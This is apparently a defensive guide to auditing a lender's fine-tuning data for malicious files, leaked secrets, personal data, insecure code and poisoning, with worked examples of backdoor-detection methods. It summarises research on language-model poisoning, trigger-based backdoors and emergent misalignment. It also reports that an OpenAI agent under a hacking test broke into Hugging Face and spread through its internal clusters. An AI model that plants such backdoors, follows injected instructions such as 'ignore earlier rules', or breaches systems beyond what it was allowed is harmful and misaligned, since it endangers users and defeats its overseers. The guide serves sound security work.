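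The maintainers of six image datasets have since begun to publish SHA-256 hashes, and the researchers added an option for checking them to the most popular download tool. But three web-scale datasets that appeared after the paper's first release still had no hashes. Researchers at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the frontrunning problem. In May 2025 the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners still described Wikipedia's snapshots as taken at known times. Their guidance repeats the $60 and 6.5% estimates from 2023 and recommends the same countermeasures.

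It is unclear how often anyone has used these methods. Carlini and colleagues looked for addresses that had changed hands and now served different images, and found no sign of an attack. The March 2026 guidance from NCSC-NZ and its partners describes adversaries as already poisoning training data and mentions several victims, but doesn't name them.

Data crawled from the web has no curator to notice a malicious edit and no original version to hash. The 2025 guidance suggests looking for consensus, for example by trusting a captioned image only if the same image and caption appear together on many different websites. The agencies recommend that organisations without the resources to vet crawled data properly not use it until an infrastructure exists for deciding what to trust.

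The lender can vet its 8,000 public records, since reading them would take about 17 working days. Avoiding crawled data entirely would be much harder, because the developers of the lender's starting model probably used a lot of it.

### Formats for documenting a dataset

The lender could keep its provenance record in a spreadsheet, but a standard format makes the record easier to exchange with suppliers and check automatically.

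A datasheet is a set of written answers to standard questions about why someone made a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. Researchers proposed the format in 2021. It has little on security, and Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, suggested also asking whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likelier target, what protections against attacks its makers applied when processing it, whether there is a list of known successful attacks and malicious access, and whether there will be security updates. Appel acknowledged that honest answers might help an attacker, and that whoever fills in the form may not know them. The lender could keep the security answers in an internal version. Nobody has tested whether the extra questions make datasets safer.

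Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. According to Google Research's *Croissant*, version 1.0 described a dataset's files and structure, and popular machine-learning frameworks could load Croissant datasets. An extension covered matters such as how people had labelled the data. Version 1.1, dated 29 January 2026 (MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification*, 2026), adds machine-readable lineage and usage policies that software can enforce (MLCommons, 2026). The new adopters include Common Crawl, which publishes the large web crawl behind many training sets, according to the ODI, a British organisation that promotes open data.

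Bills of materials came from software, where they list a program's components so that its owner can quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects it. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now describe datasets too. NCSC-NZ and its partners call the versions for AI "emerging".

| Format | What it records | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Written answers on purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance | Proposal from 2021; Appel's security questions date from 2025 |
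| Croissant | Files, structure, lineage and usage policies, for software to read | Version 1.1, January 2026; Common Crawl among the adopters |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The datasets, models and software that make up a system | Common for software; SPDX 3.0 (2024) and CycloneDX 1.5 (2023) extended them to machine learning |
| Content credentials | Origin and edits of an image, video or other media file, in signed metadata attached to it | The agencies recommended them in 2025; less suited to short text records |
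| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Fields on a dataset's source, history and permitted uses | Version 1.0 in 2024 from a group of large companies; the standards body OASIS later took up the work |
| Dataset signature | Who approved an exact version of the data | Works with any of the other formats |

A datasheet for people to read, a Croissant file with the lineage, and a signature covering both would be enough for 50,000 records. The lender would add a bill of materials for the whole assistant, so that it could find every system trained on the vendor's records if the vendor later reported a problem.

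The form matters less than whether people fill it in and use it. Appel reports that in a study of model cards, the equivalent of datasheets for models, fewer than half the models had a card, and fewer than 20% of the cards covered risks, limitations and biases. The rates for datasheets may differ.

Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness in the hashes of the datasets they studied. Two older collections of face images came with hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each checked them. The publishers of LAION-5B, a later and larger collection, released hashes of each link and caption but not of the images, so someone who saw the column of hashes could easily have thought they protected the images. An auditor should therefore recompute a few hashes to find out what they cover, and change one record in a test copy to see whether the training software rejects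 it.

### Faults that provenance does not reveal

Suppose one vendor worker wrote 250 poisoned records as part of the job. The origin, dates and worker number are correct, the vendor signed the file, the hashes match at every step, and training starts without a warning. NCSC-NZ and its partners note that hashes verify data against its source but do not reveal changes made before publication. The Atlantic Council similarly notes that encryption and access controls do not stop poisoning, which calls for filtering the data itself.

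Some definitions of data integrity cover more than a hash can check. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the American edition of the May 2025 guidance, defines integrity as the degree to which people can trust data because of its provenance, lineage and conformity with an organisation's rules. For data in transit, integrity in the guidance means only that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly, which a hash can test.

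Biased records can also have perfect provenance. If the lender's own staff gave customers from one district worse answers, the log will show only that those answers are authentic.

Data can contain serious faults even when its origin is known. LAION-5B recorded the web address of every image, yet in December 2023 researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. They found 1,673 such links, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. In August 2024 LAION announced a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which it had produced with child-protection organisations, using their lists of known links and image hashes (LAION, 2024). Those lists worked because somebody had already examined the images. No such list exists for the poisoned answers that a vendor's worker might have written last month, so the lender's auditors still have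 to examine the records themselves.

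## Checking files and contents for security flaws

Auditors check for malicious files first, because every later check has to open the files. Security staff do this while the delivery is still in quarantine, then search the records for secrets, personal data and insecure code.

### Files that can run code

The best-known danger is Python's pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object, such as a table of questions and answers. Legitimate files import and call functions to rebuild complicated objects. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can use the same kind of instructions to import the function that runs operating-system commands and pass it a command. The command runs while the file loads, before anyone has seen a record.

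Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created on Hugging Face in the year to June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. According to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), monthly downloads from model repositories that use pickle rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. These figures cover models, not datasets, but the lender is also downloading a starting model.

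*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) sorts 15 formats by whether they can carry code. The table below starts from that list and adds the formats and precautions that matter most for datasets.

| Format | What can happen on loading | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle and its relatives (joblib, dill, cloudpickle) | The file can run any code | Ask for another format |
| NumPy arrays (.npy, .npz) | Plain numbers are safe, but an array of other objects contains pickle | Keep the loader's pickle option off |
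| HDF5 | Some models in this format carry code, and a dataset can point to other files on the computer | Open only in isolation and block references to outside files |
| Python loading script | The script is a program | Read it as code |
| JSON, CSV, Parquet, Safetensors | The file contains only data | Use an up-to-date reader, and do not open an unknown CSV in a spreadsheet, which may run formulas in its cells |

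Some datasets on Hugging Face used to come with a loading script, a Python program that fetched and arranged the data, and in 2024 the site's standard loading function ran that script by default. Zhao and colleagues monitored a copy of the site for over three months. They found nine datasets with malicious loading scripts among 176,000, and 91 malicious models among 705,000. The malicious code included programs that gave an attacker remote control of the computer or stole passwords from its browser.

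Version 4.0 of Hugging Face's dataset library, released in 2025, dropped support for loading scripts, which broke some datasets. NelsonGc reported in *Datasets 4.0.0 RuntimeError* that GAIA, a test for AI assistants, no longer loaded, and a maintainer replied that there had not yet been time to convert it. Data scientists can get round the problem by installing an older version of the library, but this brings the risk back. Auditors should therefore check which version the training scripts use.

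### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent undergoing a test of its hacking ability broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset. It had found two flaws in how the company's servers automatically open and process datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's account of both flaws.

The first flaw involved an HDF5 file. The format lets a dataset keep its numbers in a separate file and refer to that file by name. The agent's dataset referred to files on Hugging Face's server, so the software read those files and returned their contents as data. The contents included passwords, access tokens and the server's source code. The second flaw involved the dataset's configuration, where the agent put a template that ran code when the software filled it in.

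The agent collected more credentials from that server and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since closed both routes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. The HDF5 file did not need to contain malicious code, so a malware scanner would probably have passed it. The agent would have gained much less if the server had held no credentials and had no route to other machines.

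### What public repositories scan for

Hugging Face runs separate scans for known malware, for suspicious instructions in pickle files, and for passwords and access keys. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* states that the malware scan covers every file at each change. Since October 2025 the site has also displayed VirusTotal results for models and datasets (VirusTotal, 2025).

A clean label on the site is useful but weak evidence that a file is safe. Qin and colleagues found 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, of which the site marked 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" label appears on a third of these files, so it gives users little to act on. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result, and a missing label can mean that the scan is pending or has failed. NCSC New Zealand and its partners cite 2025 research in which malicious models reached popular sharing platforms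 without any security check flagging them.

The scanners' error rates explain some of this. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models (25.1%) in Qin and colleagues' tests. ModelScan, another common tool, missed every sample of a new attack that hides the dangerous function's name. None of the three scanners tested could read pickle data packed in certain unusual ways, although the AI software would still load it.

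Their scanner, DITTO, follows the file's instructions one by one without carrying out the dangerous ones, then judges whether each function call makes sense for rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The same team built both the scanner and the benchmark, so a new attacker may have more success against DITTO.

Another defence is a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes one that blocked all known attacks in the paper's own evaluation. Qin and colleagues note that the loader also blocked 51 of 252 harmless models.

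An organisation that needs a particular model may have to accept these error rates. The lender's dataset is easier to check because its questions and answers are plain text, which never needs pickle. The lender can refuse every pickle file, and if it rejects a harmless one, it only has to email the publisher to ask for JSON or Parquet.

### Opening an unknown dataset

For the public dataset of 8,000 records, security staff could work through these steps:

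1. Copy the files to a disposable virtual machine with no network connection, no passwords and no access to other storage.
2. Identify each file from its contents, because an attacker can choose the file's name and extension. Unpack archives and check the files inside them too.
3. Run a malware scanner and read any scripts. Python's own tools can list a pickle file's instructions without following them.
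4. Open the data with a reader that accepts only plain data, and write the records to a new JSON or Parquet file.
5. Hash the new file, move only that file out of quarantine, and delete the virtual machine.

Converting the data drops any code attached to the original files but does not change what the records contain. A record can still include instructions aimed at AI tools, such as an order to ignore earlier rules, so a language model that helps screen the data should not have permission to run commands or send messages.

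OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, recommends in *Development-time threats* that outside data, data preparation and training be kept in separate areas, with access only for people who need it. At the lender, the person who downloads a public dataset would then be unable to write directly to the folder that the training job reads.

### Finding passwords and keys

Secret scanners look for strings that resemble credentials. Many companies issue keys in a fixed format, which makes them easy to match. For example, Amazon's long-term access key identifiers consist of AKIA followed by 16 characters.

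For keys without a fixed format, a scanner can measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the share of the string made up of its *i*-th distinct character. A string of 32 different characters has an entropy of 5 bits per character. The password "Summer2024!" has about 3.1, so a scanner that flags anything over 4.5 bits would miss it. Such a scanner would also miss every key shorter than 23 characters, since a string of 22 different characters reaches only 4.46. Lowering the threshold catches more passwords but also flags order numbers, file codes and web addresses.

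Some scanners then test whether a key is live by trying to log in to the service that issued it. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, used this test on Common Crawl's December 2024 archive, which contained 2.67 billion web pages in 90,000 files. Twenty servers each downloaded a file, split it into separate pages and ran the scanner TruffleHog on them, repeating this until they had covered the whole archive.

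The scan found 11,908 different live secrets on 2.76 million pages, or about one in every 970 scanned. Of these, 63% appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times. The figures exclude strings that looked like secrets but failed the login test, which Leon says were far more numerous.

In 2023, NVIDIA's security researchers ran TruffleHog on about 3.5 million code files from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, and found more than 140 working credentials. They warned that TruffleHog can find only the types of credential it knows. Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* adds that a key can fail the test and still work, for instance if the provider's service was down at the time.

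Counting only live keys makes sense for billions of pages, but with 50,000 records, the lender should review every candidate, checking repeated strings only once. The login test also needs an internet connection, which the quarantined machine lacks. Security staff can copy the candidate strings to a separate machine and test the lender's own credentials there. A public scanner could not test a password for the lender's internal database, which is the password most likely to appear in the lender's support transcripts.

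The owner of a live password found in the dataset has to change it, because copies may remain in the original transcripts and in backups after it is deleted from the dataset. After the Common Crawl scan, Leon's company, Truffle Security, worked with the providers whose customers were most affected, and together they cancelled or replaced several thousand keys.

### Finding personal data

Detectors of personal data combine several methods. Patterns find items with a regular form, such as email addresses and telephone numbers. For some numbers, a checksum can remove many false alarms. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a random number passes the checksum one time in ten. If 2,000 of the lender's transcripts contain a 16-digit application number, a pattern for card numbers would flag all of them, and the checksum would leave about 200.

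Names and street addresses have no fixed form, so detectors use a language model trained to label them in text. The model uses the surrounding words to tell whether "Rose" is a customer or a flower. Such models tend to do worse on text unlike their training data, such as hurried messages without capital letters. A model trained on few names from a particular language will miss more of them, which leaves customers with those names less privacy.

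A published error rate is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on the lender's transcripts, and the lender should measure its own. Suppose 20,000 of the 30,000 transcripts contain a customer's name. A detector that finds 95% of names would leave about 1,000 in the data. To estimate the miss rate, a person marks every name in a random sample of transcripts and checks which ones the detector missed. If the detector finds all 300 names in a sample, the true miss rate could still be as high as 1%, so up to 200 of the 20,000 names might remain.

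Staff can replace each name or number with an invented one, which keeps the sentence natural. Replacement also removes a working key from a programming example, but the example will still teach the model to write keys directly into code. As Leon points out, training does not distinguish valid secrets from invalid ones, so both reinforce the habit.

### Code that teaches bad habits

Auditors look for insecure code examples with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. The analyser breaks the code into its grammatical parts and compares them with rules for known mistakes. Better analysers also follow data through a program, for instance to check whether a customer's input reaches a database command unchecked.

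NVIDIA's researchers ran the analyser Semgrep on the Kaggle files with 162 rules. They first converted notebooks, which mix code with notes, into ordinary Python files that Semgrep could read. They also turned off one rule whose warnings they could not connect to any real attack. The most common finding was unsafe loading of saved data, mainly with pickle. They cautioned that only some of the findings were likely to be exploitable, and that a rule set with more rules for one kind of mistake will produce more findings of that kind.

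The lender's code is harder to analyse because it sits inside answers. Someone has to extract each query and label its programming language. Many queries will be fragments, and an analyser given only one line cannot determine whether the rest of the program made the input safe.

Suppose 5,000 records contain a database query and 400 of these queries are insecure. An analyser with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate would flag 240 insecure queries and 460 secure ones, so about a third of its warnings would be right. It would miss the other 160 insecure queries, which would stay in the data. A security engineer would need about three working days to review all 700 warnings at two minutes each. Rewriting the 240 insecure queries as safe ones is better than deleting them, because the model is then trained on the correct form in the same situation.

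Whether those 160 matter depends on how they got there. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, tested the effect of removing ordinary bad code. A static analyser found security or other quality problems in 4.98% of the functions in their training set. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on the whole set and another on the set without the flagged functions, then had each write 551,000 Python functions. Problems appeared in 5.85% of the first model's functions and 2.16% of the second's, and the second model's code worked about as well. However, the same kind of tool checked both the training data and the results, so these percentages leave out any flaws it cannot recognise.

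Filtering did much less against deliberate poisoning in *SafeTune* (Rezakhani, Mashnoor and colleagues, 2026), which studied code that describes computer chips. Poisoned examples in the training data taught a model to add a hidden malicious circuit when a request contained a trigger. The researchers built two filters. One represented each design as a graph of how data flows through it and removed designs that resembled known malicious circuits. The other scored several rewordings of each request for suspicious language and kept the safest one.

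Without filtering, the attack succeeded on 94% of test requests for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 96% for CodeLlama-13B. Filtering the training data reduced these rates only to 91% and 94%. The test had 125 requests, so the improvement is only a few requests per model and could be chance. Scores on an ordinary test of chip design hardly changed, so the filters did little harm to the useful data.

Rewording users' requests before the model saw them worked much better than filtering. Even with unfiltered training data, it reduced the success rates to 37% and 40%, and combining the two defences reduced them to 33% and 37%. The paper does not report how many poisoned examples the filters missed. One likely reason filtering did worse is that a small number is enough, as in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues. Accidental flaws seem to matter roughly in proportion to how many remain, so an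 imperfect filter still helps against them.

### Misbehaviour beyond code

Training on insecure code can also change a model's behaviour in conversations that have nothing to do with programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests with insecure answers that did not mention the flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model almost never did. When the requests in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was the same.

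In another version, the training answers were insecure only when the request contained a trigger, and the wider misbehaviour appeared only when the trigger was present. The team's later paper in *Nature* (2026) reported harmful answers in up to 50% of cases for some models.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect without any code in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by fine-tuning models with as few as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. But most or all of the fine-tuning data in these experiments was bad, whereas 400 insecure queries would be less than 1% of the lender's records. Betley and colleagues also found a weaker effect with 500 different examples than with 6,000. A few hundred bad queries are therefore more likely to teach the lender's assistant to write bad queries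 than to make it hostile, but the lender can easily check for hostility by including some unrelated questions when it tests the trained model.

The times below are rough estimates for one person, and most of the work is reviewing what the tools flag.

| Check | Type of tool | What it catches | What it misses | Time for 50,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and loaders | File identifier, malware and pickle scanners, isolated machine | Known malware, pickle files, loading scripts | New malware and flaws in the software that reads the data | Half a day |
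| Secrets | Pattern matching, randomness test, login test | Keys in known formats and long random strings | Short passwords that people chose themselves | Minutes to run, up to a day to review |
| Personal data | Patterns, checksums, name-recognition model | Email addresses, card numbers, most names | Unusual names and details that identify someone only in combination | An hour to run, one or two days to measure errors and review |
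| Insecure code | Static analyser | Common mistakes such as SQL injection | Mistakes without a rule, and flaws that depend on missing context | Minutes to run, about three days to review 700 warnings |

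## Searching the records for poisoning before training

The lender's 50,000 records are now in plain data files, without working passwords, but any record could still be poisoned. The auditors start with the checks that take the least work, since one of these sometimes exposes a whole batch of poisoned records. Each check relies on an assumption about how poisoned records differ from good ones, and it fails against an attacker who breaks that assumption.

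### Duplicates and near-duplicates

An attacker needs many records that teach the same thing, and the easiest way to get them is to write one and copy it with small changes. A script finds exact copies in seconds by putting every record in lower case, stripping extra spaces, and grouping the records whose hashes match.

Near-copies have different hashes, so the script compares their wording. It splits each record into overlapping runs of five words and calculates the Jaccard similarity of two records, which is the number of different runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 40-word records that differ in one word near the middle have 36 runs each. They share 31 of the 41 different runs, so their similarity is 0.76, and a threshold of 0.7 would put them in the same cluster. Comparing every pair among 50,000 records would take 1.25 billion comparisons. Programs reduce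 the work to minutes with MinHash, which gives similar records similar short codes, and compare in full only the records whose codes partly match.

The auditors then read one record from each large cluster and look up who wrote the rest. Most clusters will be harmless, such as the lender's standard replies, but a cluster of 60 near-identical answers from one vendor worker deserves a closer look. Data scientists often delete duplicates as routine cleaning. If the duplicates were poisoned, this leaves one copy in the data and removes the sign that something was wrong. The 350 duplicates that a script removed from the vendor's delivery are therefore worth reading too.

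This check assumes that the attacker reused text. It will miss someone who had a language model write 250 different answers.

### Unusual words

A trigger is often a word that nobody would type by accident. To find such words, auditors count how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference set, then divide the suspect rate by the reference rate. Suppose a made-up word appears in 250 of the vendor's 12,000 records and in none of the lender's 30,000 transcripts. To avoid dividing by zero, the script treats the zero as a one, so the ratio is (250/12,000) ÷ (1/30,000) = 625. "Repayment", which appears in 3,000 vendor records and 6,000 transcripts, has a ratio of 1.25. The auditors read the records that contain the words with the highest ratios. They should also count pairs of neighbouring words, because a trigger can be two common words that rarely occur together.

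Draganov and colleagues built a filter of this kind and set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of a separate clean dataset. On a standard test set whose poisoned records contain an inserted nonsense word, it caught every poisoned record and flagged no clean ones. On a clean dataset of the researchers' own, it flagged 3.6% of the records. At that rate, the lender would have 1,800 false alarms to read.

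The check relies on the trigger being rare in ordinary text, so it would probably miss the company names and dates that other researchers have used as triggers. The reference set also has to resemble the suspect data, or the highest ratios will only reflect a difference in subject.

A related check uses a small language model to flag records with high perplexity. It works well on gibberish but poorly on fluent poison. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports one test in which the check caught 2.8% of the poisoned records at a false-alarm limit of 5%, which is less than flagging 5% of the records at random would have caught.

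Another defence deletes individual surprising words and keeps the rest of the text. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested it against attacks on Llama-2-7B, an older open model. The attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time in 10 of 16 tests, and the model answered fewer ordinary questions correctly.

### Comparing sources and workers

The provenance record also makes it easy to check each worker's records separately. The vendor's 40 workers wrote 300 records each. If one of them planted 250 poisoned records, those would be only 0.5% of the dataset but 83% of that worker's output. Even if five workers had split the 250 evenly, the poisoned records would be 17% of each one's output.

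The auditors compute the same measures for every worker, such as the average length of an answer, the share of answers that recommend each loan, and the share that contain a web address. Suppose 5% of answers recommend a particular loan, an average of 15 of each worker's 300. Chance alone would give that count a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.8. A worker with 45 such answers would be about eight standard deviations above the average.

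Checking 40 workers on 200 measures makes 8,000 comparisons, so chance alone would put about 11 results more than three standard deviations above the average. A stricter cut-off, such as five standard deviations, avoids most of these. Some workers will still stand out for innocent reasons, perhaps because the vendor gave one person all the questions about that loan, so the auditors should ask before accusing anyone. The check takes about an afternoon. It is of little use for the public dataset unless its publisher recorded who wrote what.

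Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a version in 2017 that needs more computation. It trains the model with and without each group of records and compares its accuracy. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) argue that this much retraining is infeasible for neural networks, and that it would not reveal a backdoor anyway because the data used to measure accuracy does not contain the trigger.

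### Review by a language model

A language model can read every record and flag those that look wrong. Draganov and colleagues had a model read 1,000 records and list any suspicious themes, then go through the dataset and flag the records that matched them. On the set with the inserted nonsense word, it caught every poisoned record and also flagged 6% of the rest. These false alarms lacked the trigger but contained other bad behaviour, so an auditor might have wanted to see them anyway.

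One pass over the lender's 50,000 records, at 500 tokens each, takes 25 million tokens and costs $25 at a dollar per million. Paying people to check the flagged records costs far more, because a 6% false-alarm rate means reading about 3,000 good records, which takes about 50 hours.

A reviewing model does better when it is told what to look for. On another poisoned dataset, Draganov and colleagues' word filter caught nothing, even with a clean version of the same data for comparison. A language model given a full description of the attack caught every poisoned record with no false alarms. No real auditor has such a description, but the lender can put its threat model into the prompt, for instance by asking whether an answer steers the customer towards one loan or whether a query returns every account.

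### Screening crowdsourced data

Harder tests have given much worse results. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned records with 5,040 good records of mathematical questions and answers. The poisoned records were meant to make the fine-tuned model repeat questions that other people had contributed, but they looked like ordinary mathematics and contained nothing harmful.

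The researchers ran three programs for finding unusual text on the questions, on the answers, and on both together, and also had a language model judge each record. They scored each of the ten set-ups with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flags that are right) with recall (another name for the detection rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Five of the ten set-ups caught no poisoned records. The language model scored 0.024, about what random flagging would achieve. The best score was 0.378, with 37% precision and 39% recall, from a program that learns what normal answers look like and flags those that differ. It would miss about 60 of the 100 poisoned records. In the same paper, 50 poisoned records were enough to raise the share of training questions that one model repeated almost word for word from 2.4% to 8.8%.

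In this attack, a contributor submits each question twice, once with its answer and once as the reply to a request for a question on that topic. A search for text that appears as a question in one record and an answer in another might have found the poison. The duplicate search is the easiest of the lender's existing checks to extend to do this.

### Spectral signatures

Checks that take more computing power examine how a model processes the records. The numbers a model computes internally as it processes a record are called activations, and they form a list, or vector, that can be several thousand numbers long. To get useful activations, the auditors train a trial model on the suspect data in isolation and never deploy it.

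An alternative that takes less computation is to have an existing model turn each record into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and look for records far from the rest. But that model has not trained on the poison, so it has not learned that the trigger matters. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) found that a small trigger in an image barely showed in the raw pixels but stood out in the activations of a model trained on the poisoned images. Training amplifies the trigger because the trigger strongly predicts the label.

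Their method treats each label in the dataset separately, and it works as follows:

1. Collect the activations r_i of every record with that label.
2. Compute their mean and subtract it from each r_i.
3. Find the top singular direction v, which is the direction of length one along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Score each record by ((r_i − mean)·v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
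5. Remove the highest scorers, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned records expected, and train a new model on the rest.

Here is an example with six good records, two poisoned ones, and only two activations per record. The mean is (2, 0).

| Record | Activations | After subtracting the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| Good | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
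| Good | (−1, 2) | (−3, 2) | 9 |
| Good | (−1, −2) | (−3, −2) | 9 |
| Good | (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 4 |
| Good | (0, −1) | (−2, −1) | 4 |
| Poisoned | (8, 1) | (6, 1) | 36 |
| Poisoned | (8, −1) | (6, −1) | 36 |

After centring, the squares of the first numbers add up to 100 and those of the second numbers to 20, so the activations vary most along the first number, and v is (1, 0). Removing the three records with the highest scores eliminates both poisoned records and one good one.

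Now suppose that the first four good records have second numbers of 8 and −8 instead of 2 and −2, perhaps because half of them are about mortgages and half about credit cards. The squares of the second numbers now add up to 260, so v becomes (0, 1). Those four good records score 64 each and the poisoned ones score 1, so the method deletes good records and keeps all the poisoned ones. The method relies on the poison being the largest source of variation within the group.

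Tran and colleagues showed that the method reliably separates the groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction. That distance is about 7.7σ at 10% poison, about 35σ at the lender's 0.5%, and about 17σ within the vendor's records alone. The 6 is a somewhat arbitrary constant, and a smaller gap may be enough. But the distance shrinks as the poisoned share rises, which is why auditors should run the method on one source at a time.

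The original experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled pictures, and added 250 or 500 wrongly labelled pictures with a small mark to one class of 5,000. In nine of the 16 main tests, the method removed every poisoned picture. The worst result left 57 of 250, but the retrained model misclassified 2% of marked pictures, down from 74%.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues published a second method in the same year. It also starts with a trial model and takes the activations from the model's last hidden layer, one label at a time. It compresses each record's activations to ten numbers, then splits the records into two clusters with k-means, which assigns every record to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats until nothing changes. In the first version of the example above, it would separate the six good records from the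 two poisoned ones.

K-means always returns two clusters, even when all the data is clean, so the auditors have to judge whether the split means anything. Chen and colleagues compared three ways to do this:

- **Size.** Clean labels usually split close to half and half, and at worst 70 to 30. When 15% of a label's records were poisoned, the split was typically 85 to 15.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how much closer the records are to their own cluster than to the other. Clean labels scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two of ten poisoned labels scored only 0.09 and 0.10.
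- **Retraining without the cluster.** If a model that has never trained on the smaller cluster disagrees with most of its labels, those records are probably poisoned. This was the most reliable test and the most expensive.

Detection was close to 100% in all the experiments. In one, the researchers added a made-up signature to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. When they listed the most common words in each cluster, the signature came first in the smaller cluster's list, next to "good" and "fun", so an auditor could have understood the attack from that list alone.

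### Results on language models

Both methods date from 2018 and need labels, which question-and-answer records do not have. Auditors can use sources or topics in place of labels, but records on a topic such as mortgages vary far more than pictures of birds. The attacks in the original tests also poisoned 5% or more of a class, whereas a few hundred records can be enough to poison a language model.

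Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that write summaries of computer code. Researchers usually adapt the method to code by scoring records along ten directions instead of one, but this setting was not the best in six of the nine attack scenarios. In one of them, changing the settings cut the attack's success rate after filtering from 100% to 4.3%. The best settings depended on the share of poisoned records, which an auditor does not know in advance. When the share was 1%, the average success rate after filtering was 11% with ten or more directions and 98% with fewer than ten. At 5% and 10%, fewer directions worked slightly better.

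Most of their tests used small models designed in 2020 and 2021. They also tried the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, which is closer in design to current language models, with 1% of the data poisoned. Better settings reduced the success rate of one kind of trigger from 100% to 50% and another from 25% to 12.5%. A trigger that was the same in every poisoned record stayed at 100% under both settings.

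Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed correlated only weakly (0.31) with whether the backdoor still worked, while the share of remaining records that were clean correlated more strongly (0.76). An audit report should therefore estimate how many poisoned records are left, which also fits the finding that the absolute number matters.

Poison without a trigger is even harder to find. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure code in a training set with insecure code that did the same job, without changing the accompanying descriptions. Even with 20% of the data poisoned, the best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. On clean data, spectral signatures flagged 10% of the records, and one activation clustering set-up flagged 61%.

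A static analyser did better, with an F1 of 0.70 when 20% of the records were poisoned. At 5%, it found 35 of 60 poisoned records and raised 80 false alarms. The analyser the lender has already run is therefore probably a better check on its database queries than either activation-based method.

Newer methods look at gradients. A record's gradient is the change that training on that record alone would make to the model's weights. GradSentry, the method that Zhao, Xu and colleagues propose, takes the gradient for the model's last layer and finds its 16 largest singular values, which measure how strongly it pushes in different directions. It divides each by their total to get shares *pⱼ* and computes

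*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* log *pⱼ* / log 16.

This is the same entropy that secret scanners use, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The researchers reason that a model has to learn both the ordinary task and the trigger from a poisoned record, which spreads the record's gradient over more directions and raises *H*. The method scores each record separately, so it does not depend on poisoned records forming a cluster.

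With 10% of the data poisoned, GradSentry caught every poisoned record in all 16 tests on Llama-2-7B, and the attacks stopped working. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per record, or at most 42 minutes for the lender's data. It also raised many false alarms. On one of the four datasets, only a little over half of the records it flagged were poisoned, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 9%. At that rate, the lender would have to read about 4,400 good records along with any poisoned ones. The attacks were also easy to detect in a sense, because they all taught the model to add the same malicious link to its answers, and a search for repeated web addresses would have found the link.

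### Why every check needs an assumption

NIST cites a theoretical result from *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) that nobody can tell a backdoor from an ordinary feature of the data without making some assumption. To illustrate this, the researchers pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and kept the correct label, "cat". A model trained on the altered collection leaned towards "cat" whenever someone added a hat to a picture of something else. The poisoned pictures were correctly labelled, and they were plausible because some cats do wear hats in photographs.

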